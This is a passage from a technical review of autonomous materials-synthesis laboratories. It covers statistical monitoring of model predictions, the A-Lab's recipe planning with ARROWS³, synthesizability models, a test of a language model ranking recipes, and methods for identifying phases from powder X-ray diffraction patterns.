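The laboratory records a standardised residual for each experiment, z = (measured − predicted)/√(σₚ² + σₘ²), where σₚ and σₘ are the stated uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. For example, if a model predicts a band gap of 1.50 ± 0.10 eV and the laboratory measures 1.80 ± 0.05 eV, z is 2.7. If the predictions and uncertainties are sound, z averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and about one value in 20 lies beyond ±2.

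For a yes-or-no result, such as whether a compound formed, the equivalent residual for n independent attempts is (successes − np)/√[np(1 − p)], where p is the predicted chance of success. If the predicted chance is 80% and four of ten attempts succeed, the residual is −3.2. A bad recipe could produce the same value, so this residual tests the whole chain of predictions, not just the energy prediction.

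Patterns in the residuals are more informative than single values. An average far from zero indicates bias. Too much scatter around zero means the stated uncertainties are too small, and large residuals confined to one family of compounds suggest the model is out of its range there. To catch a slow drift, the laboratory can keep a running sum, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5), and raise an alarm when it passes 5. This method, standard in factory quality control, detects an upward bias of one standard deviation after about ten experiments on average, with a false alarm roughly once in 930 experiments. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects a downward bias.

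This scheme is unreliable if the laboratory applies it only to experiments that its software chose. Because of the selection effect, the predictions for those experiments are too optimistic even when the model is within its range, so the scheme would raise false alarms. To avoid this, the laboratory can draw some experiments, perhaps one in ten, at random from all the candidates that the model scored. Their residuals carry no selection effect, and ten of them determine the average z to within about 0.3, enough to reveal a bias of one standard deviation. These experiments also test compounds that the model rejected, which the loop would otherwise never make, so they provide the only direct evidence of false negatives. Since most random candidates are poor, the laboratory can draw more heavily from those near the decision boundary, provided it records the selection probabilities and weights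 the results accordingly.

After an alarm, the software should stop choosing experiments in the affected family of compounds while the laboratory looks for the cause. Repeating the measurement, and measuring a well-known material alongside it, shows whether an instrument has drifted. If the measurement stands, the laboratory should run a DFT calculation on the same compound. If DFT agrees with the measurement, the surrogate is wrong, and retraining it on new DFT data can correct it. If DFT agrees with the surrogate, the error is in DFT or in the identification of the sample. More DFT training data won't correct either, so a person needs to check both. The laboratory should also reconsider the decisions it made since the last satisfactory controls, including the candidates it rejected.

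Retraining can introduce new errors. *An AI-ready fine-tuning framework for accurate machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes models that, after fine-tuning for battery materials, kept only 8% to 72% of the repulsion that stops atoms from collapsing into each other in DFT. Ordinary simulations did not reveal the problem, and all 57 test runs finished normally. A stress test that pushes pairs of atoms together and checks the energy revealed it without any new DFT calculations. Before a retrained model chooses experiments again, it should pass such a test and then a set of random control experiments that were not used in the retraining.

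## Making the predicted compound, and what a failed attempt shows

A compound that passes the computational checks still has to be made. The A-Lab tries to make it with a fixed routine, and each choice in that routine limits what anyone can conclude if the target doesn't form.

### From a list of candidates to the furnace

To choose targets, Szymanski and colleagues started with Materials Project entries that had no experimental record and lay less than 10 meV per atom above the hull. They dropped compounds of only one or two elements and those containing radioactive, very rare or toxic elements. They kept oxides, phosphates, silicates and a few similar classes, because sulfides and some other materials are awkward to handle. They also dropped every composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of syntheses extracted from more than 24,000 publications, which left 432 candidates.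 Calculations predicted that 146 of these would withstand oxygen, carbon dioxide and water vapour at furnace temperatures, and the 57 targets came from these 146. According to DFT, 50 of the targets are on the hull and seven are just above it.

The recipes for one target, MgNi(PO₃)₄, show how the software uses past literature. The first recipe uses the most common precursor for each element, which gives magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and the ammonium phosphate NH₄H₂PO₄. For the second, a model compares the target with 28,598 known materials and picks BaMg₂(PO₄)₂ as the most similar one with a different set of precursors. Chemists make that compound from barium carbonate, magnesium oxide and another ammonium phosphate, (NH₄)₂HPO₄. The software replaces the barium carbonate with nickel oxide, so the first two recipes differ only in their phosphate. Three more recipes come from less similar compounds.

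The A-Lab averages the temperatures predicted for the five recipes and rounds to the nearest hundred, here 900 °C. This lets all five share a furnace, which holds up to eight samples, but a recipe may then be heated to a temperature quite different from the one predicted for it. The furnace first heats to 300 °C at only 2 °C per minute, to give the phosphates time to react before they evaporate. It then heats at 15 °C per minute to the final temperature. A chemist who finds the product only partly reacted would often grind it up and heat it again, but the A-Lab's software cannot direct the lab to do this.

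In its first campaign, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target. According to a later correction, the lab made 36 of the 57 target compounds and failed to obtain 17, while four results were inconclusive. Recipes from the literature models produced 30 of the 36, and they worked more often when the known compound they were based on closely resembled the target.

### How ARROWS³ learns from a failure

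ARROWS³ (Autonomous Reaction Route Optimization with Solid-State Synthesis) is the active-learning algorithm that plans the A-Lab's next recipes when those from the literature fail. In *Autonomous and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis*, Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) based it on the assumptions that solids react mostly two at a time, where their grains touch, and that a reaction that releases more energy (has a larger driving force) tends to go faster.

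The algorithm first ranks the possible sets of precursors by ΔG, the change in free energy when they turn into the target. The most negative value comes first. For each intermediate phase that a low-temperature run reveals, ARROWS³ looks for two ingredients that could have combined to make it. If only one pair fits, it stores that reaction and uses it to predict the intermediates in sets that nobody has tried. It then ranks those sets again by the energy still available:

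ΔG′ = ΔG − ΔG(intermediates)

Here ΔG(intermediates) is the part of the free-energy change that the early reactions have already used up.

The paper's sodium tellurium molybdate, Na₂Te₃Mo₃O₁₆, is a good example because the compound is slightly unstable and easy to miss. The laboratory had 23 sets of precursors and two temperatures, 300 and 400 °C. The four sets with the most negative ΔG produced no detectable target. Each had formed Na₂Mo₂O₇ on the way, and from there the last step runs uphill:

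Na₂Mo₂O₇ + 3 TeO₂ + MoO₃ → Na₂Te₃Mo₃O₁₆, ΔG′ = +13 meV per atom

After six experiments ARROWS³ had stored four reactions that led to Na₂Mo₂O₇, and it began to avoid them. Every later set gave at least 30% of the target by weight. The sixteenth experiment, with Na₂O, TeO₂ and MoO₃, formed Na₂MoO₄ instead, which leaves a step that runs slightly downhill:

Na₂MoO₄ + 3 TeO₂ + 2 MoO₃ → Na₂Te₃Mo₃O₁₆, ΔG′ = −8 meV per atom

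The yield was 62% after four hours. The researchers then held a new sample for eight hours and got 94%. When they replaced MoO₃ with MoO₂ and kept everything else the same, they detected none of the target compound.

They also tested ARROWS³ on the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₆.₅ (YBCO). They ran all 188 combinations of 47 precursor sets and four temperatures, then used the recorded results to compare how quickly several search methods found good recipes. Ten experiments had produced YBCO without detectable impurities. ARROWS³ found all ten within 87 experiments, while three general-purpose methods needed about 165. However, a laboratory usually needs only one good recipe, and one of the general-purpose methods found three within its first 12 experiments, faster than ARROWS³ did. These methods also had only a label for each precursor and no chemical information, so the comparison mostly shows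 that chemical knowledge helps.

In the A-Lab's campaign, ARROWS³ improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had previously had zero yield. Stored reactions also reduced the number of experiments needed. For CaTiNiP₂O₉, the A-Lab had 72 possible experiments, but it had already recorded that calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide below 700 °C. Recipes with the hydroxide would therefore repeat those with the oxide, and removing the duplicates left 48.

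The method succeeds partly by trying reactions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. The supplement by Szymanski and colleagues gives an example with the calcium iron phosphate from the first section. After four recipes had ended in the same two unhelpful intermediates, ARROWS³ picked two sets of starting powders that included pairs it had no data on. One set ended in the same intermediates. The other gave diffraction peaks at 800 °C that matched no known phase, and at 1,000 °C it produced the target with a yield of 75%.

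ARROWS³ is limited because it ranks recipes by energy alone and ignores how fast atoms diffuse or crystals start to grow. Its assumption that phases react two at a time can also fail when part of the sample melts, because more than two phases can then react at once.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A laboratory shows that a compound can be made by making it and identifying it correctly. A failed attempt shows only that the precursors used did not produce the compound under the temperatures and times tried.

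A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a compound can't be made if the routine usually succeeds with compounds that can. Suppose a chemist gives a compound an 80% chance of being makeable, and the routine finds a recipe for 60% of makeable compounds. After a failure, the chance that the compound is makeable falls to 0.8 × 0.4/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2), or 62%. If the routine found recipes for 95% of makeable compounds, the same failure would lower the chance to 17%.

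The YBCO experiments show how easily a synthesis routine can fail to make a known compound. Chemists have made YBCO for decades, yet 95 of the 188 experiments produced none that the diffraction software could detect. Barium carbonate, the usual source of barium, never gave a pure sample. The standard recipe needs more than 12 hours at 950 °C, with regrinding between heatings, while these experiments heated the samples for at most four hours and to at most 900 °C.

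The A-Lab first tried to make BaGdCrFeO₆ with four recipes at 1,000 °C. It then repeated them at 700 °C, added a fifth set of precursors and checked two sets at 800 °C. Barium and chromium kept forming BaCrO₄, and gadolinium and chromium kept forming GdCrO₃. After 11 runs the software had no distinct route left and recorded a failure. The researchers suspect that DFT overestimated the target's stability, but the runs alone don't show whether that or a poor choice of precursors was the cause.

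Szymanski and colleagues sorted their 17 failures as follows.

| Cause they give | Targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 | At least one step with a driving force below 50 meV per atom |
| Evaporation of a precursor | CaCr₂P₂O₉ | 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom in the product, where the recipe had 0.66 |
| Glass instead of crystal | Mo(PO₃)₅ | Samples melted and cooled without crystallising |
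| Wrong calculated stability | La₅Mn₅O₁₆, YbMoO₄, BaGdCrFeO₆ | Known or suspected DFT errors for compounds of these elements |
| Target calculated as unstable | Ta₄PbO₁₁ | An energy slightly above the hull |

The evidence for these causes varies a lot in strength. The evaporation was measured. For YbMoO₄, the researchers traced the problem to a setting in the Materials Project's calculations that made a competing oxide, Yb₂O₃, appear less stable than it is. The explanation for Ta₄PbO₁₁ is weak, because the A-Lab did not clearly fail with any of the other six targets that DFT put above the hull.

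"Slow reactions" is the largest group, and that explanation is mostly inferred from calculated energies. The researchers tested it by hand, heating six of the 11 mixtures to higher temperatures and regrinding and reheating the products of the other five. Each method yielded one more compound, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄. For the remaining nine, slow reaction is still a hypothesis. A small driving force doesn't prove that a reaction is too slow, since Na₂Te₃Mo₃O₁₆ formed well in a step that released only 8 meV per atom, the same amount that ARROWS³ treated as a dead end for the calcium iron phosphate.

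Counting the two rescued compounds raises the success rate from 63% to 67%. Also leaving out the three targets with suspect calculations raises it to 70%. But those three are failures of prediction, so they should be included when measuring how often a predicted compound can be made.

### Models that predict whether a compound can be made

Several groups have trained models to predict synthesizability directly from a compound's composition or structure. Databases hold many compounds that chemists have made but almost none that are confirmed to be impossible to make, so the groups usually use positive-unlabelled learning. This method treats known compounds as positive examples and all others as unlabelled, then labels as negative the unlabelled ones least similar to the known ones.

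For models that predict whether a compound can be made, developers mostly report recall on compounds that chemists have already made, typically 80 to 90%. Recall doesn't penalise false positives, so a model that called every compound makeable would score 100%.

In *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues looked for another way to catch overprediction. They asked where successful syntheses lie on two calculated scales. One is energy above the hull. The other, Γ, rates a recipe:

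Γ = w₀ΔG + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂

ΔG is the energy change when the precursors form the target. C₁ measures how much more strongly they would form the best competing product than the target, and C₂ measures how strongly the finished target would react with leftover precursors. The w terms are weights. A lower Γ is better, and each compound gets the Γ of its best recipe.

The second scale can distinguish between recipes for compounds that lie about equally far above the hull. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are 31 and 33 meV per atom above it. But the reported recipe for LaNb₃O₉ has a Γ of 102 meV per atom, compared with 40 for the LaGaO₃ recipe, because the ingredients of LaNb₃O₉ react much more readily to form LaNbO₄.

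Among 2,495 published reactions that made three-element oxides, 92% had a Γ below 100 meV per atom. The researchers took 100 meV per atom as a rough upper bound on both scales. They generated 2,673 hypothetical oxides with an AI model, estimated their energies with CHGNet and ran four synthesizability models on them.

| Test | Share of the 2,673 that pass |
|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | 77% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% |
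| PU-CGCNN | 50% |
| SynthNN | 14% |
| Within both thermodynamic bounds | 16% |

The best evidence of overprediction comes from the 679 compounds more than 200 meV per atom above the hull, where a successful synthesis would be exceptional. PU-CGCNN predicted that 39% of them could be made, PU-CGNF 56% and SynCoTrain 66%. CHGNet tends to make generated compounds look too stable, so the overprediction is probably worse than these percentages show. SynthNN rejected nearly all the very unstable compounds, perhaps because its training included artificial formulas that look less like real materials than database entries do. But it also rejected three quarters of the 136 compounds that CHGNet placed on the hull, so it may be too strict.

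The 16% is not an estimate of how many of these compounds chemists could make, because the bounds show only that most successful syntheses fall below 100, and most attempts below 100 could still fail. Γ also covers only recipes with two solid precursors and leaves out reaction speed. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that current synthesizability models probably offer no more than the thermodynamic calculations, and that only experiments can validate them.

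### How a language model judges recipes

Language models can also propose or rank recipes, but published recipes are a poor test of this skill because a model may have read the answer and the literature rarely reports which recipes failed. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test built from new experiments at Altrove, a company in Paris.

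Researchers tried to make eight oxides, three of which had never appeared in the literature. They kept the precursors for each oxide the same and tested each under the same 30 conditions, varying the temperature, time, atmosphere and number of heating steps. They measured purity, the target oxide's percentage of the sample by weight, for 233 of the 240 attempts. The other seven samples fused to their crucibles, evaporated or were lost.

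The researchers showed GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, pairs of recipes for the same oxide and asked which recipe in each pair would give the purer product. They tested every pair in both orders. The model was right 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they hid the target and the precursors, accuracy fell only to 68%. When they hid the temperatures instead, it fell to 56%. The model chose the hotter recipe in 72% of the pairs that differed in peak temperature.

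That rule is sensible for most of these oxides, which formed better at higher temperatures. But one of the new compounds formed better at lower temperatures, and on that compound the model scored 62% with the chemistry visible and 25% without it. So the model does use some chemistry, which here helped it avoid applying the rule where it didn't hold.

The model's accuracy was 78% on known compounds and 62% on new ones. With only four known and three new compounds, the difference could be chance (p = 0.11). If it is real, it is more likely due to temperature than to the model remembering published recipes. Higher temperatures helped the known compounds much more consistently than the new ones, and the gap grew to 75% against 53% when the researchers hid the chemistry so that the model could not tell which compound it was judging.

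Van Tilborg and colleagues also replayed the experiments as a search that tries three recipes per round. Before any results were in, the language model's ranking correlated at 0.47 with the true order. A Gaussian process, which had no data yet, did worse than chance but caught up by the second round. Always trying the hottest recipes first found good recipes earliest on average, but did very badly on the compound that is best made at low temperatures. A language model is therefore most useful for choosing the first few experiments.

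The study is small, and it provides little evidence about how to choose precursors because the researchers held those fixed. They named only one of the eight oxides, the battery material Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, to keep the others out of future training data. This protects the test but prevents other laboratories from checking most of the identifications.

The purities also show how much the threshold affects whether an attempt counts as a failure. Two of the three new compounds made up at most 41% and 27% of the powder, respectively, across the 30 conditions. Both had formed, but they would count as failures under the A-Lab's rule that the target must make up more than half of the powder.

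### What records of failed reactions add

Lee, Cruse and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract 80,806 solid-state syntheses from the literature, 18,869 of which mention impurities. The dataset is useful, but most of its recipes are ones that researchers thought worth publishing, and attempts that produced none of the target mostly stay in lab notebooks.

*The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, July 2026) is a systematic alternative. The A-Lab heated every pair of 46 common precursors, 1,035 pairs covering 39 elements. Each mixture contained equal numbers of the two metal atoms. The lab held each mixture at temperature for only one hour, so that the samples would preserve early intermediates and reveal pairs that react slowly or not at all.

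The temperature was two thirds of the lower of the two melting points, an old rule of thumb, rounded down to the nearest hundred degrees and kept between 200 and 1,100 °C. The laboratory recorded the measured heating curve and the masses before and after. The dataset contains 1,351 diffraction scans and 1,950 fits to them. Two experts graded the result for each scan, and a third decided when they disagreed.

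Each pair has one of five outcomes:

- unreacted, with only the precursors left
- transformed, where a precursor changed but the target did not form
- partially reacted, with the target and leftover precursors
- completely reacted, with the target and no detectable precursors
- physical failure, such as a sample that turned to liquid or clay and that the robots could not handle

Because such records include failures as well as successes, they can be used to calculate success rates. The A-Lab's first recipe for any target uses the most common precursors in the literature. For YBCO, that would be barium carbonate, but no precursor set containing it gave a pure product. Barium oxide, a less common choice, succeeded in 46% of the sets that contained it. A model trained only on published successes could not learn this difference in success rates.

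They also help to explain later failures. If a four-ingredient recipe stalls, a laboratory can check whether two of the ingredients are known to form a stable by-product or not to react with each other. The A-Lab identified 88 such pairwise reactions in its first campaign, and ARROWS³ can reuse them for any target with the same ingredients.

The records can also supply the negative examples that synthesizability models lack, if each label includes the reaction conditions. The dataset lists barium carbonate's melting point as 811 °C, so the rule sets the heating temperature for its mixture with iron oxide at 500 °C. In the first campaign at the A-Lab, the same two powders had reacted by 800 °C. A label of "unreacted" after an hour at 500 °C would be correct and useful, but without the time and temperature it would wrongly train a model to predict that the two powders do not react.

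## Identifying the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern

The A-Lab's decision to stop or try another recipe depends on how its software reads a single powder X-ray diffraction (XRD) scan.

### How a powder pattern arises

The atoms in a crystal lie on parallel planes a fixed distance d apart. X-rays of wavelength λ that reflect from successive planes reinforce one another only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law, where n is a whole number:

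nλ = 2d sin θ

A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so for every spacing some of them are at the angle needed to diffract the X-rays. The diffractometer records a peak at 2θ, the angle between the incoming and diffracted beams. Most laboratory instruments use X-rays from copper, with a wavelength of 1.5406 Å (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In magnesium oxide, the planes that give the strongest peak are 2.108 Å apart, so sin θ = 1.5406/(2 × 2.108) = 0.365 and the peak appears at 2θ = 42.9°.

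The peak positions give the size and shape of the unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats through the crystal. The peak heights depend on which atoms sit where in the cell, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. In *Enhancing deep-learning training for phase identification in powder X-ray diffractograms*, Schuetzke, Benedix and colleagues (2021) describe the pattern of a mixture as the sum of its phases' patterns, weighted by how much of each phase is present.

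The pattern does not measure composition directly. Manganese has 25 electrons and chromium 24, so swapping one for the other barely changes the peak heights. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sample that could contain either of two compounds with the same structure, MnCr₂O₄ and CrMn₁.₅O₄. Their cubic unit cells measure 8.435 and 8.479 Å along each edge, which puts their strongest peaks only 0.19° apart. In an instrument with a radius of 150 mm, mounting the sample a quarter of a millimetre too high or too low shifts that peak by almost as much.

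Other properties of a sample alter its pattern. Very small crystals broaden the peaks. Plate-shaped crystals tend to lie flat, which strengthens some peaks and weakens others, an effect known as texture or preferred orientation. Glass gives no sharp peaks, so the usual calculation finds each phase's share of the crystalline material only. If 40% of a powder is glass and the target makes up 60% of the rest, the software reports 60%, but the target's true share is 36%, too low to count as a success at the A-Lab.

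### Rietveld refinement and its residual

In Rietveld refinement, software starts from assumed crystal structures, calculates their diffraction pattern, and adjusts the model until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. It can adjust the amount of each phase, the unit-cell dimensions, the peak widths, the background and the sample height. A detailed refinement also adjusts the positions of the atoms and the fraction of each position that an element occupies.

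The usual measure of the remaining misfit is the weighted profile residual:

Rwp = 100% × √[Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σwᵢyᵢ²]

yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, and ŷᵢ is the calculated intensity at the same angle. The weight wᵢ is 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the uncertainty of the measured intensity, so more precise measurements count for more.

No value of Rwp separates right structures from wrong ones. Toby (2006), in *R factors in Rietveld analysis*, simulated two patterns with the same peaks and the same discrepancies between model and data. Rwp was 23% without any background but 3.5% with a strong one, because the strong background made up most of the intensity and is easy to fit.

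Rwp is more fairly judged against Rexp, the residual that noise alone would leave if the model were perfect. For such a model, χ² = (Rwp/Rexp)² should be close to 1. But counting for longer usually raises χ² even as the structure gets more accurate, because small flaws in the modelled peak shapes become large compared with the noise. A wrong structure fitted to a noisy scan can therefore have a better χ² than an excellent structure fitted to a precise scan.

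Adding a phase also tends to lower the residual slightly, because the extra phase absorbs some noise or a flaw in the peak shapes. It can't make the best fit worse, because the fit can always set the phase's amount to zero. Tong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable machine learning framework for multiphase identification from powder X-ray diffraction*, describe a pure sample of Li₂TiO₃ in which their software also reported LiTiO₂, a similar compound that wasn't there, because including it improved the fit.

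A good fit with one structure is also no evidence against another that nobody has tried. *Ambiguous structure determination from powder data* (Schlesinger, Fitterer and colleagues, 2022) reports four structures for the organic compound 4,11-difluoroquinacridone that all fitted the same powder pattern. All four were chemically sensible, but they had different unit cells, molecular packing and hydrogen bonds. A commentary, *Solving molecular compounds from powder diffraction data* (Altomare, 2022), links the ambiguity to poor-quality data and notes that all four structures met the usual reliability criteria.

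Toby advises looking at the plotted fit and asking whether the model makes chemical sense. Another check is a Le Bail fit, in which the software adjusts the peak heights freely without a model of the atoms. If it fits much better than the Rietveld refinement, something is wrong with the assumed structure. If the two fit equally well, the remaining misfit comes from the peak shapes or the background.

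Language models that analyse diffraction data often rely too heavily on Rwp. *AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) tested ten models on 134 tasks. In one task, nine of the ten accepted a change to the fit that lowered Rwp but left a new peak unexplained. The models averaged 57.8 out of 100 overall. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 81.1, but it also graded the reports, including its own, on the 34 tasks that used full workflows. A smaller model's score on decisions about whether to accept a fit rose from 72.5 to 90 when it made explicit checks first.

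### Neural networks trained on simulated patterns

Refinement can only test phases that somebody proposes. Several groups have trained neural networks to propose phases from a diffraction pattern, mostly using simulated data because measured patterns with reliable labels are scarce. In *Neural Network-based Classification of Crystal Symmetries from X-Ray Diffraction Patterns* (2018), a network trained on simulated patterns assigned about 50% of measured patterns to the right space group, one of the 230 possible symmetries of a crystal.

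In *A deep-learning technique for phase identification in multiphase inorganic compounds*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify phases using 1,785,405 simulated mixtures of 170 compounds containing strontium, lithium, aluminium and oxygen. It identified the phases in real samples almost perfectly, but only when they were among those 170 compounds. A typical classifier divides its probability among the phases in its training data, so it mislabels any other phase as one of them.

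Szymanski, Bartel and colleagues (2021), in *A probabilistic deep learning approach*, measured how adding solid solutions to a network's training data affects its accuracy. They first trained the network on 140 compounds of lithium, manganese, titanium, oxygen and fluorine, then tested it on simulated patterns of 20 solid solutions that contained the same elements but were not in the training data. It found the right structure for 11. They then added 115 hypothetical solid solutions to the training data, made by interpolating between known compounds, and the retrained network found the right structure for 19. Its accuracy on the original compounds fell from 92% to 89%.

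For mixtures, the network identified one phase, the software subtracted that phase's peaks, and the process repeated on the remaining pattern. In simulated two-phase mixtures, this method identified 92% of the main phases but only 64% of the minor ones, mostly because the subtraction was imperfect. For familiar phases, the network's confidence averaged 93% when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong. In its first campaign, the A-Lab used similar networks trained partly on patterns simulated from the calculated structures of its targets. Other researchers later contested many of the resulting identifications.

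### How Dara searches for the phases

Dara (Data-driven Automated Rietveld Analysis), which the A-Lab now uses, needs no training. It tests combinations of known structures by refinement and returns several answers if several fit.

The user supplies the pattern and the elements that the sample may contain. To build the set of reference phases, Dara collects the known structures made of those elements, removes duplicates, and discards any listed in the Materials Project at more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. It keeps structures that have no Materials Project entry.

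Refining every combination would take too long, so Dara first compares lists of peaks. It sorts them into four groups: matched, wrong intensity (the right position but a height off by more than a factor of five), missing (measured but not predicted by the candidate) and extra (predicted but not measured). Each candidate then gets a score, where each I is the total intensity of a group and I(measured) that of all the measured peaks:

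Score = [I(matched) + I(wrong intensity) − 0.1 I(missing) − 0.5 I(extra)] / I(measured)

Suppose the measured peaks add up to 100 units, and a candidate matches 40 of them, leaves 60 unexplained and predicts another 10 that are absent. Its score is (40 − 6 − 5)/100 = 0.29. An absent peak lowers the score more than an unexplained peak of the same size, because another phase could add a peak to the pattern but couldn't remove one.

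Dara then builds a search tree in which each node is a combination of phases. It refines a combination, finds the peaks still unexplained, scores the remaining candidates against those peaks, and creates a new branch for each promising candidate. The strongest peak of each added phase must be weaker than those of the phases already present, so the search never tries the same combination twice. A branch ends when another phase would improve a background-corrected residual by less than 2%, or when the combination reaches five phases. Both limits guard against adding phases that only fit noise. Dara also lets the unit cell change by no more than 1%, which makes it harder for a wrong phase to fit.

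Many reference phases have almost identical patterns. Dara groups those that are at least 90% similar and continues the search with one representative of each group, the phase with the highest figure of merit:

FoM = 1/[(1 − ρ) + ΔU]

The term 1 − ρ measures the misfit, and ΔU is the sum of the percentage changes in the three edges of the unit cell. In the manganese–chromium sample, the refined edge was 8.454 Å. To match it, the reference cell of MnCr₂O₄ would have to expand by 0.23% along each edge, giving a ΔU of 0.68, while that of CrMn₁.₅O₄ would have to shrink by 0.29%, giving 0.88. If the two fitted equally well, Dara would rank MnCr₂O₄ higher. The true composition probably lies between them, because the starting powders contained equal numbers of manganese and chromium atoms. The penalty favors the closest reference phase, and the remaining difference in edge length suggests that the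 sample is a solid solution.

Finally, Dara refines the surviving combinations again with looser limits and keeps the group with the best fits. It ranks them, lists the look-alikes for each phase and marks any unmatched peaks. For one sample containing lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, it returned four groups of solutions with Rwp between 2.20% and 2.33%. They shared two main phases. The third could be SiO₂, NaCo₃O₄, Al₂CoO₄ or one of a family that includes Co₂SiO₄. These candidates can't be told apart because they all have a prominent peak near 36.5°, where the sample has one, and too many of their other peaks overlap with those of the main phases.

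### Dara's tests

Fei and colleagues first mixed ten commercial powders into 20 combinations of two or three. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every ingredient and nothing else. With two-minute scans, Dara correctly identified 18 mixtures and Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 16. Both of Dara's errors were missed phases. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 and Jade 18. This was a fairly easy test, because the databases contain good reference structures for all ten powders. Even with 20 correct answers out of 20, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

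The second test used the products of 20 A-Lab reactions, many of them incomplete. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so the researchers counted how often the proposed phases accounted for every peak, although a set of phases can do that and still be wrong. A human expert accounted for every peak in 16 samples, Dara in 15 and Jade in 7. But the expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the close result is only weak evidence that Dara matches an expert working alone.

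Dara and the expert failed on the same four samples, possibly because the products contained phases missing from the databases. Dara also failed on a fifth sample, where it chose the wrong form of yttrium oxide. The correct form has a peak near 20°, but the sample's main phase also has a weak peak there, so Dara attributed the peak to that phase.

Dara cannot identify a phase that has no reference structure. Fei and colleagues found that it failed on disordered lithium–manganese–titanium oxides for this reason. When this happens, it usually returns no result or a poor fit, which is easier to notice than a classifier's confident wrong label. Dara also sometimes proposes lithium or sodium metal, even though they would react in air, because their few strong peaks easily match other peaks. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) reports that Dara found the major phases in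 all of that laboratory's samples, but sometimes fitted several phases to one peak or missed weak impurities.

### Faster filters before refinement

Dara took a median of 89 seconds per pattern in everyday use, with a median of 281 reference phases, but samples with many candidate phases can take hours. Three programs published in 2026 narrow the list of candidates before refinement.

*Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (Yadav, Cheng and Doucet, 2026) describes RADAR-PD, a program that reduces each pattern to 64 broad bins so that small peak shifts hardly matter. A neural network compares the sample's bins with those of each candidate and keeps 10 to 20 candidates. Before refinement, the program changes each candidate's unit cell by up to 3% to line up its peaks with the sample's. In one sample that was about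 a quarter copper, the database's unit cell for copper was about 1% too small. Refinement from that starting point can push the estimated amount of copper towards zero.

*MatDiffract* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts simulated patterns into lists of numbers that describe the peaks' positions, heights, widths and shapes. It then retrieves the entries most similar to the measured pattern and refines them. The reference structures come from density functional theory (DFT), which can misplace peaks. For titanium dioxide, the DFT unit cell was 2.3% too long in one direction until refinement corrected it.

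Tong and colleagues' program, GALAXI, has a separate small network for each phase, trained only to detect whether that phase is present. Every network can therefore reject an unfamiliar pattern, and researchers can add a phase without retraining the others. The library covers 64,594 structures. A modified version of Dara then refines the phases that the networks detect.

| Program | Test patterns | Result | Comparison |
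|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR-PD | 291 minerals | 79.7% correct | Dara, 64.3% |
| MatDiffract | 875 single-phase minerals | 91.3% correct | Jade, 68.7% |
| MatDiffract | Two-phase mixtures | 85% correct | Jade, 55% |
| MatDiffract | Three-phase mixtures | 70% correct | Jade, 40% |
| GALAXI | 61 samples with one to four phases | F1 of 0.935 | Modified Dara alone, 0.817 |

These tests use different samples and scoring rules, so their results cannot be used to rank the three programs. The evidence for RADAR-PD's lead over Dara is the weakest. The mineral database does not link each pattern to one reference structure, so Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the labels, then kept those that passed a refinement and a visual check. They also used GPT-4 to judge whether each program's answers matched the labels. An answer counted as correct if any of the phases returned was right, so the test did not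 penalise false positives.

MatDiffract's drop from 85% to 70% when a third phase is present matters more to a synthesis laboratory than its score on pure minerals, because furnace products are often mixtures. The 40 mixtures were also well crystallised, and Wang and colleagues have yet to test the program on solid solutions, samples containing glass, or strongly textured powders.

With 365 candidate phases, GALAXI's filter cut the average analysis from 862 seconds to 24.5. But refinement can't recover a phase that the filter has rejected, and the networks are reliable only within the range of distortions in their training data. When Tong and colleagues shifted all the peaks by 0.3°, the limit used in training, the networks still gave the correct phase a probability above 0.999. At 0.75°, the probability was close to zero. The networks gave molybdenum oxide a probability of 0.052 when the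 sample was strongly textured, and 0.998 after one minute of milling had made the crystals' orientations more random.

An analysis can identify the right phases and still get their amounts wrong. RADAR-PD analysed neutron data from a sample of LK-99, the supposed room-temperature superconductor that became famous in 2023. It found the same two main impurities as a published analysis, but put LK-99 at 56% of the sample instead of 41%. Under the A-Lab's rule, 56% would count as a success and 41% as a failure.

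### Putting probabilities on the answers

Dara ranks its solutions without estimating how likely each one is. CrystalShift, developed by Chang, Ament and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Phase Labeling and Lattice Refinement for Autonomous Material Research*, also searches a tree of phase combinations, but it estimates a probability for each combination M using Bayes' rule:

P(M | data) ∝ P(M) × ∫P(data | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

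P(M) is the probability of the combination before the measurement, and θ is its adjustable parameters, such as the unit-cell dimensions. The integral averages the fit over all the parameter values plausible beforehand, whereas Rwp measures the fit only at the best values. An extra phase adds parameters, and most of their values fit badly, so the average favours the simplest combination that explains the pattern. If only one in 100 equally plausible settings of the extra phase fits at all, the phase is worth adding only if that setting makes the data more than 100 times as likely as they are without the phase.

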